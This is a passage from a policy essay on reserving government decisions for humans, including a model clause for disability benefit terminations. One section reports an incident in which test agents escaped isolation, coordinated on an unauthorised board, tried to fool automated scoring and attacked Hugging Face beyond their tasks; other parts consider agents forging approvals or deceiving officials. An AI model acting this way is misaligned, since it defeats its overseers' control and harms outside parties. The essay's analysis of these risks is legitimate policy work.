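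Reserving functions for humans would do much less to keep governments dependent on their citizens. The US has about 1.3 million lawyers in a labour force of roughly 170 million, so keeping every lawyer in work would preserve less than 1% of jobs. A legislature would have to reserve a very large share of ordinary work to protect the tax revenue that makes a government depend on its workers.

Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their proposals, but they expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Cigna's denials in 1.2 seconds suggest that people can get around a rule even when the software is very simple.

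Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it, although people have often fought over new technologies. The bans on AI therapy and New York's job protections fit Jedlička's description of negative feedback, on a small scale.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Voters and unions can resist now because governments and employers still need them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters and unions will have less power to resist later, so anyone who wants laws that reserve functions for humans has a reason to get them enacted early.

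### Power through advice

An AI agent that advises everyone who holds a reserved post may not need to hold one itself. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could give presidents much greater control over the executive branch. DiNapoli (2026) quotes his claim that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional".

In an interview with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein described one way this could work. The White House would train an "oracle" on the president's speeches and other public statements, and update it with the president's reactions to a sample of its decisions. Officials would have to clear their own decisions with it. The oracle would be most useful for decisions made far below the president's level. A model that scored asylum applications, for example, could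 be tuned to reject everyone under one president and admit everyone under the next.

This arrangement could comply with every reservation, because people would still hold every post. The best reply is that an official whose action is required can still refuse, and that a law can restrict how AI assists officials as well as who makes the final decision. For example, it could require officials to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.

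That should work against an obviously shocking order. It would work less well against a system that lowers each asylum score slightly, because an official would find no reason to object in any single file. Goldsmith doubts that the US government is competent to build such an oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein agrees that a version covering the whole government is unlikely that soon, but says that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal.

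### Rivals that don't reserve

A firm that keeps people in jobs its rivals have automated may have higher costs. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to make some firms uncompetitive, and countries face similar pressure from each other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) agrees that competition can force companies to replace employees they would rather keep, but treats this as a reason to have a law. A firm that promises on its own to keep employees puts itself at a disadvantage, which a law avoids by binding its competitors too. California's law, for example, requires every health insurer it covers to use a clinician for medical denials, so none can legally save money by dropping the clinician.

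Foreign rivals, which the law doesn't reach, don't compete for much of the work that governments reserve. No foreign government can end an American's disability benefit or decide an American's lawsuit. Reserving these functions mainly costs money. If each of the 21 reviewers costs $100,000 a year, careful review adds about $17.50 to the cost of each decision about a benefit typically worth more than $1,000 a month.

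This reply fails where countries compete directly, as in war. A country that required people to direct every AI experiment could also fall behind in research. An agreement between rival countries would reduce this competitive pressure, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest that it will be hard to reach.

### Agents that ignore the rule

A misaligned agent pursues goals its developers did not intend. Laws on who may sign a prescription are directed at people, and they give such an agent no reason to comply.

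But a reservation also binds the people who must accept the act, such as the pharmacist or the judge, so it doesn't depend entirely on the agent's compliance. To get around it, the agent would have to forge an approval or mislead the person who gives it. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues for registering AI agents, partly because people harmed by an unregistered one may have no practical legal remedy. Registration would also help a pharmacist or a court check who they were dealing with, though it wouldn't stop an agent from deceiving the doctor who signs.

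A reservation also limits what an agent controls before anyone discovers a problem. A misaligned model that has been running a benefits system by itself already has the power to stop payments. If the law had restricted it to preparing files, the agency could switch it off and finish the work by hand, as long as the agency still employed people who knew how.

### The record of human officials

Humans committed the massacre at My Lai and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that an AI system should be compared with the officials a government actually has, so it doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

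Another objection is that officials who can refuse a president's unlawful orders can also stall lawful ones, even though voters elected the president and not the officials. Harry Truman reportedly predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this, do that" and that nothing would happen. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner describes today's bureaucracy as slow, unaccountable and almost impossible to fire.

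Australia's Robodebt scheme gives some support to each side. It automatically averaged people's incomes and used the result to claim debts from welfare recipients. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that a royal commission found the method unlawful. Senior officials had kept the scheme going for years despite warnings, which reflects poorly on human judgment. But staff used to investigate income discrepancies themselves before raising a debt, and dropping that step helped the government pursue about 433,000 people.

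The best reply to this objection is that there are many officials and they disagree, so a large abuse needs many people to go along with it, and one person's mistake affects fewer cases than an agent's would. This holds even if officials are no wiser than machines. Agencies also can't yet show that agents would do better. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) analysed 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents and found no test that met all its criteria for use in government.

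The objection shows that reserving every function for humans would be a mistake. Rozenshtein suggests imagining any new presidential power in the hands of the other party. People of both parties might then want a human to approve an arrest or the decision to cut off a benefit. They would have less reason to object to an agent that translates forms or clears a backlog of routine applications, uses that Schneier and Sanders welcome.

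### Dangers that involve no legal act

An AI agent would need others to recognize its prescription or court judgment as valid, but it wouldn't need such recognition to break into a computer, design a more capable AI system or persuade someone to believe something false.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved no reserved act. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

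OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete. The agents began working together on ways to fool the automated scoring, and by 11 July about 700 of them were taking part in the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

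The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* initially reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

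In its investigation, METR relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

No existing reservation seems to have covered any of this. OpenAI needed no licence to build or test the prototype. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the relevant section of Executive Order 14409, a US order on advanced AI, expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it, so it isn't a function reserved for people. The agents also exercised no official authority and advised no clients or patients.

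A new reservation might not have helped either. OpenAI could have complied with a law requiring a person to approve each test, because people launched this one. A rule that a person must approve any contact with an outside company's systems would have been more relevant. But OpenAI already meant to confine the agents, and the technical barriers failed. The agents could have got around a legal requirement for approval in the same way.

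The incident also complicates the argument from human refusal, which is mainly about agents that obey a leader too well. These agents pursued a project that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. One agent did decline to take part and called the attack malicious in its reasoning, according to a case quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. If 700 employees had planned a break-in, someone would probably have told a manager or the police, but no law requires a company to use people for this kind of testing.

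AI research is equally open to agents. US states don't license AI researchers, and an agent doesn't need an official's signature to design a better model. Persuasion is a partial exception, because the therapy laws reserve therapeutic conversations for people. Otherwise, an agent may generally make the same lawful arguments a person could, including to officials who must approve its requests.

### Where a reservation would hold

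The effect of a reservation depends mostly on whether the danger requires an act that other people must carry out or accept:

| Risk | Effect of a reservation | Main condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders plainly unlawful arrests, prosecutions or benefit cuts | Real limit | Many people must have to act, and be able to refuse |
| A misaligned agent tries to use official powers | Real limit | Someone must check that a person really approved the act |
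| AI advice tilts thousands of routine decisions | Delay | Officials rarely see the overall pattern |
| People gradually lose skills and influence | Delay | Employers and governments have growing reasons to evade the rule |
| Rival armies stop requiring people to approve strikes | Delay | The rule binds only one side |
| Agents break into computers, do AI research or persuade the public | Irrelevant | Nobody has to accept the act for it to work |

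Even where reserved functions do limit AI agents, the limits depend on officials who can refuse orders without losing their jobs. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article by O'Keefe and colleagues hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, lists recent pressures on such checks. They include mass firings of inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, and attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against government misuse. A president can replace officials who refuse, but finding willing successors takes longer than changing an AI agent's instructions.

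The value of a delay depends on what people can do with the time. A few weeks may be enough for a court to block an unlawful mass termination of benefits. Rival governments would probably need years to agree on which military decisions to keep in human hands.

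## Drafting and enforcing a reservation aimed at AI

The main US rule that reserves government work for government employees may not apply to AI agents, because Congress wrote it with contractors in mind. Rookard, a law professor, wants Congress and the executive branch to create a category of "inherently human functions" that agencies could not delegate to algorithms.

### Rookard's inherently human functions

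Rookard argues that relying on an algorithm threatens an agency's independence, accountability and capacity much as relying on a contractor does, and that it calls for similar safeguards. He began writing about government algorithms because he thought other scholars had paid too little attention to this similarity to outsourcing, according to Loyola University New Orleans' *Professor Rookard Focuses on Algorithmic Governance in Recent Law Review Articles* (2026).

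The contracting rule began as policy, not as a constitutional requirement, so Congress and the White House could adopt a rule about AI the same way, without waiting for a court to find a constitutional right to a human decision. A later Congress could repeal the AI rule just as easily.

Rookard would reserve functions that could cause lasting harm to someone's well-being that would be difficult to remedy, whereas the contracting rule defines them by how closely they are tied to the public interest. Awarding a contract for office furniture is inherently governmental under the contracting rule, but a mistake there is unlikely to cause anyone lasting harm. Ending a disability benefit seems to meet both tests. If the agency was wrong, it can repay the money, but that doesn't return a flat the recipient lost in the meantime or make up for months without treatment. Renewing a benefit would probably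 not meet Rookard's test, so software could do it.

A test based on harm is also harder to evade than one based on discretion, such as Germany's. Replacing discretion with detailed criteria wouldn't avoid a harm test, because the recipient loses just as much either way. A harm test is weaker where each person suffers only a little harm. It might not cover an agent that reads millions of people's records but never makes a decision about any of them.

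Rookard wants a bottom-up process to fill in the details, with priority for the groups that algorithms affect most. For disability reviews, that would mean asking recipients which steps they want a person to handle. An ordinary public consultation might not achieve this. The people who sent 30,000 form letters about the draft contracting policy didn't get what they asked for. Asking people before drafting would work better, but it takes longer, and they won't all agree. Some recipients would probably prefer a fast automated renewal to waiting months for a human.

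Rookard's proposed enforcers include agency ombuds offices (which handle complaints from the public), inspectors general, and people who sue over a breach that directly harmed them. This would improve on the contracting rule, which gives nobody a right to sue. But an ombuds office can often only recommend a remedy, a president can fire inspectors general, and a lawsuit comes after the harm.

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that legislatures and courts have the capacity or insight to control agencies' algorithms, and argues for law that develops inside the agencies. This objection is serious when a court must judge whether a model weighs medical evidence properly. It matters less under a reservation, because a judge needs a record but no technical knowledge to decide whether an official opened the file.

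### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* starts from accountability instead of harm. It describes a "non-delegable core" of decisions that governments can't legitimately leave to algorithms. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must take part in making them, so reviewing the results later isn't enough.

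The paper distinguishes its case for a non-delegable core from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1970s argument that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. The paper's case doesn't depend on any such defect, so better AI wouldn't shrink the core.

One objection is that humans already write the rules an algorithm applies, but the paper argues that the core consists of decisions for which no rules written beforehand are adequate. Another suggestion is to have a second AI system check the first, but this adds no one who can bear responsibility. The strongest opposing argument, according to the paper, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. The paper accepts this but argues that someone must still be open to sanction or removal.

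A law that requires a human decision-maker is only as effective as the sanctions officials face in practice. Human officials were behind Australia's Robodebt scheme throughout, yet it took a royal commission to establish who was responsible. The law should therefore also specify what happens when the decision-maker, or their manager, ignores it.

The paper gives a single welfare determination as an example of a decision in the core, so the core seems to cover renewals as well as terminations and is broader than Rookard's test. The paper's criterion of moral judgment would be hard to use in a statute, because an agency could claim that its own criteria leave nothing to judge.

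The core also covers patterns across many decisions, and this idea is more useful to a drafter. The paper's main example is content moderation, where no single deletion matters much but millions can narrow public debate. In disability reviews, an agent might be slightly harsher on people with mental illness than on those with physical conditions. An official who reads one file at a time would not notice this, so someone has to monitor the overall results and have the power to correct them.

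### What the drafting choices cost

A statute can list the reserved functions or state a general test. With a list, staff know what they may automate, but the list goes out of date, and an agency may rename a function to escape it. A general test covers functions nobody thought of, but the agency is the first to judge whether its own plan is harmful. To reserve the decision to end a disability benefit, a statute only needs to name it. The New York State Legislature combined a list with a general test in its LOADinG Act bill, which named public assistance benefits and added any function with a material impact on a person's rights, liberties, safety or welfare.

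Reserving the whole review for humans would require people to request hospital records by hand, which is expensive and does little to protect recipients. Reserving only the final decision costs much less but leaves a lot of power with whoever designed the system. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* calls this the "oversight fallacy". Officials answer for the results, while the choices of data, goals and trade-offs stay hidden in the design. A reviewer could check thousands of recommendations without learning that the agent gives little weight to chronic pain.

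The law can reduce this problem by controlling what assistance the reviewer sees and when. If she sees the recommendation first, she may look only for reasons to agree with it. Recording her own view first takes longer and doesn't fully protect her from bad advice, as the experiment with CORA showed. But it gives the agency evidence of what she thought before she saw the recommendation.

New York's drafters tightened the definition of meaningful human review before the bill became law. An earlier print of the New York State Legislature's bill defined it as "review or oversight" by trained people with authority to alter the decision. The enacted definition, in *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401*, required "review, oversight and control" of the process, and authority to approve, deny or modify any decision. It still set no minimum time and didn't require anyone to read the file, so one trained supervisor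 watching thousands of decisions might have satisfied it.

A fixed minimum time for each decision would waste effort on simple files, and managers might treat it as the maximum for difficult ones. A required average would be better because it would determine how many reviewers are needed while letting a reviewer spend an hour on a file that needs it. The EU's directive on platform work, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, has a vaguer staffing rule. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, platforms need sufficient staff with the training and authority to oversee and override automated decisions. Mondaq's *The Gig Is Up* adds that a human must take decisions such as suspensions and dismissals. A platform can dispute how many people are sufficient, whereas a required average sets a number.

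The directive also protects these overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. A narrower rule against punishing reviewers who disagree with the machine's output wouldn't have helped Debby Day, the Cigna doctor whose managers threatened to fire her for being slow. The protection also has to cover reviewers who take the time needed to read the file. That makes it harder to remove a reviewer who is slow because she is lazy, so the agency needs a way to judge quality other than by speed.

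Records can help show that a person reviewed a file, but some kinds prove little. New York's original law required agencies to send impact assessments to the governor and legislature, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. An assessment describes a system in general and can't show that anyone read a particular file. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence, though she could open a document without reading it. Managers can also use detailed logs to enforce the kind of speed targets that the law is meant to prevent.

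Test files would measure reviewers' attention more directly than agreement rates do. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An inspector general could mix in invented disability cases with a wrong recommendation and count how often reviewers catch the error. If an agency handles 10,000 decisions a month, adding 100 test files at 20 minutes each would take 33 hours, about a fifth of one reviewer's monthly hours.

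Penalties should fall on the agency or its managers, since a reviewer with too little time may have had no real choice. Fining a public agency mostly moves money from one public budget to another. Cancelling a decision to end a benefit works better, because the agency then has to keep paying it. However, some people who have recovered will keep getting payments for longer.

A right to sue needs equally careful wording. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical state prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a "person" under the civil rights statute and the state may be immune. A reservation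 should therefore name the agency as the defendant and remove its immunity.

Legislators also have to decide when to reconsider the rule. New York's job protections expire in July 2028 unless the legislature extends them. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) sets a review for December 2029 but stays in force. A review date suits a reservation better than an expiry date, because the agency that wants to automate can always lobby for repeal, while recipients may not know that their protection is about to end.

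### A model clause for the disability letter

A clause that makes these choices might read as follows:

1. Only a human employee of the agency may decide to end, suspend, reduce or not renew a disability benefit.
2. The employee must read the medical evidence and anything the recipient has submitted, then write a provisional decision with reasons, before seeing any recommendation, score or summary from software.
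3. Software may gather and index the file. It may make a recommendation after the provisional decision and draft the letter after the final one.
4. The agency must employ enough reviewers to spend an average of 20 minutes on each decision. It may not set a maximum time.
5. The agency may not penalise or reassign a reviewer for disagreeing with software, for taking the time to read a file, or for refusing to decide on an incomplete one.
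6. The agency must record what the reviewer opened and wrote, and send the recipient that record with the letter.
7. A decision that breaches paragraph 1, 2 or 6 has no effect, and the benefit continues. The recipient may sue the agency for any loss, and the agency may not claim immunity.
8. The inspector general must test reviewers with files that contain known errors, compare outcomes for different groups of recipients, and publish the results twice a year.
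9. Within four years, the inspector general must report to Congress on whether to change this section. The section does not expire.

The 20-minute figure is a guess, and Congress would need to time reviewers on real files before choosing a number. Frank Pasquale supports requiring written reasons, arguing in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that a responsible person must express the reasons for a legal decision in language. Requiring reasons alone would be too weak, since a model can write them in seconds.

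An agency that wanted to keep the human role as small as possible could try several ways around a clause like this:

| What the agency might do | Words that prevent it |
|---|---|
| Make every benefit expire yearly and let the agent refuse renewals | "or not renew" |
| Show the reviewer a summary in place of the file | "must read the medical evidence" and "before seeing any recommendation, score or summary" |
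| Have one official approve a whole batch | "write a provisional decision with reasons" and the 20-minute average |
| Set a target of four minutes | "may not set a maximum time" |
| Move reviewers who often disagree to other work | "penalise or reassign" |
| Keep no evidence and claim that someone read the file | "has no effect, and the benefit continues" |
| Let reviewers leave files open without reading them | "test reviewers with files that contain known errors" |

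Software that indexes a file can make the one document that matters hard to find. The forms a reviewer fills in can also steer her reasoning. Examiners of disability claims document their analysis in a program called eCAT, and Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* asks whether limiting how an official can reason through a case may have the same effect as removing one of the possible outcomes. The clause lets reviewers write any reasons they like, but an agency could still replace the blank text box with a menu of reasons. Adding "in their own words" to the clause's second paragraph would help.

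The clause also doesn't control whom the agency chooses to review. An agent could select mostly the president's opponents, and honest reviewers would correctly find that some of them had recovered. The comparison of outcomes might reveal this, but only if it includes the people the agent never selected. It would be safer for Congress to also require random selection or published criteria.

### AI that follows the law

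O'Keefe and colleagues propose regulating the AI agent itself. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For high-risk government roles, they suggest requiring an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before an agency may deploy it. They also suggest that courts could set aside official directives issued by agents not trained to follow the law.

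They don't take a firm position on banning AI agents from government, but they give three reasons to doubt such a ban. Agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI that humans can't evaluate alone, and a country that held back from using agents might fall behind its rivals. The first reason applies to disability reviews, but the other two hardly do.

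O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent trained to follow the law should stick to a statute's words or look to its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. A perfectly obedient agent might end benefits over a missed form that a human examiner would have overlooked.

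Law-following AI can supplement a reservation but can't replace it. It could stop an agent from carrying out a plainly illegal order to cut off a president's critics, but a recipient would still have no human to answer for the decision. The two also strengthen each other. A reservation alone gives a misaligned agent no reason to comply, whereas an agent that reliably followed the law would refuse to send a letter cutting off a recipient until an official had decided.

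### Consent from Congress

A law-following AI can still exploit gaps in the law, because anything the law doesn't forbid is legal. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) acknowledges this limit and proposes that Congress individually approve the most dangerous government uses of AI, somewhat as the Senate confirms senior officials. O'Keefe argues that one system could eventually do the work of an entire department, so choosing it may matter as much as choosing the department's head.

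Congress would name the protected functions, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the country. Using AI for these functions would be illegal by default, with exemptions for testing and perhaps for narrow AI tools. To use any other AI system, the president would submit that specific system to Congress with its test results, safeguards and permitted users, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to approve it. Approval could expire after a set time or lapse if the agency broke a condition. Employees who wilfully used AI without approval would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them.

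One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe accepts the concern and proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. A gridlocked Congress would leave the ban in place. The larger risk may be that Congress agrees too easily because the president's party controls it.

Benefit decisions aren't among O'Keefe's examples, so the disability letter would need no approval unless Congress added it. Where the scheme applies, it doesn't guarantee a human decision, because an approved system may do the work. The scheme therefore supplements a reservation by determining who can lift it. An agency's AI officer can now issue a written waiver of human oversight for high-impact AI, but a comparable exception under O'Keefe's scheme would require an act of Congress.

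### Delegation with limits and review

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law for rules on when to let AI help govern AI. Congress and the courts already oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. They give each agency a limited task and a guiding principle, require it to consider the evidence and give its true reasons, and let the public comment. Courts then check the agency's process even when they can't judge whether its decision is right.

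In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system researches and proposes the level of risk at which a company must fully evaluate its models, and an accountable human might still accept or reject the proposal. He suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with humans or under close human direction. His framework, which he presents as a preliminary sketch, can therefore include reservations.

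For low-stakes work, such as renewing a benefit when nothing has changed, limits and review could replace a reservation. Mistakes there are easy to correct, and requiring a human each time would slow everyone's payments. For ending a benefit, limits and review could only supplement a reservation, because court review depends on the recipient suing and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining models could eventually reveal more about their reasoning than courts can learn about an agency's. That would strengthen the accuracy argument for replacing human reviewers, but recipients would still lack a person who can be held responsible.

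Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, also warns that procedural requirements have accumulated since 1887 in ways that "ossify capacity without ensuring democratic control". The model clause has nine paragraphs for one kind of letter, and an agency that had to follow a similar clause for every decision might have time for little else. That is a good reason to reserve few decisions and staff them properly.
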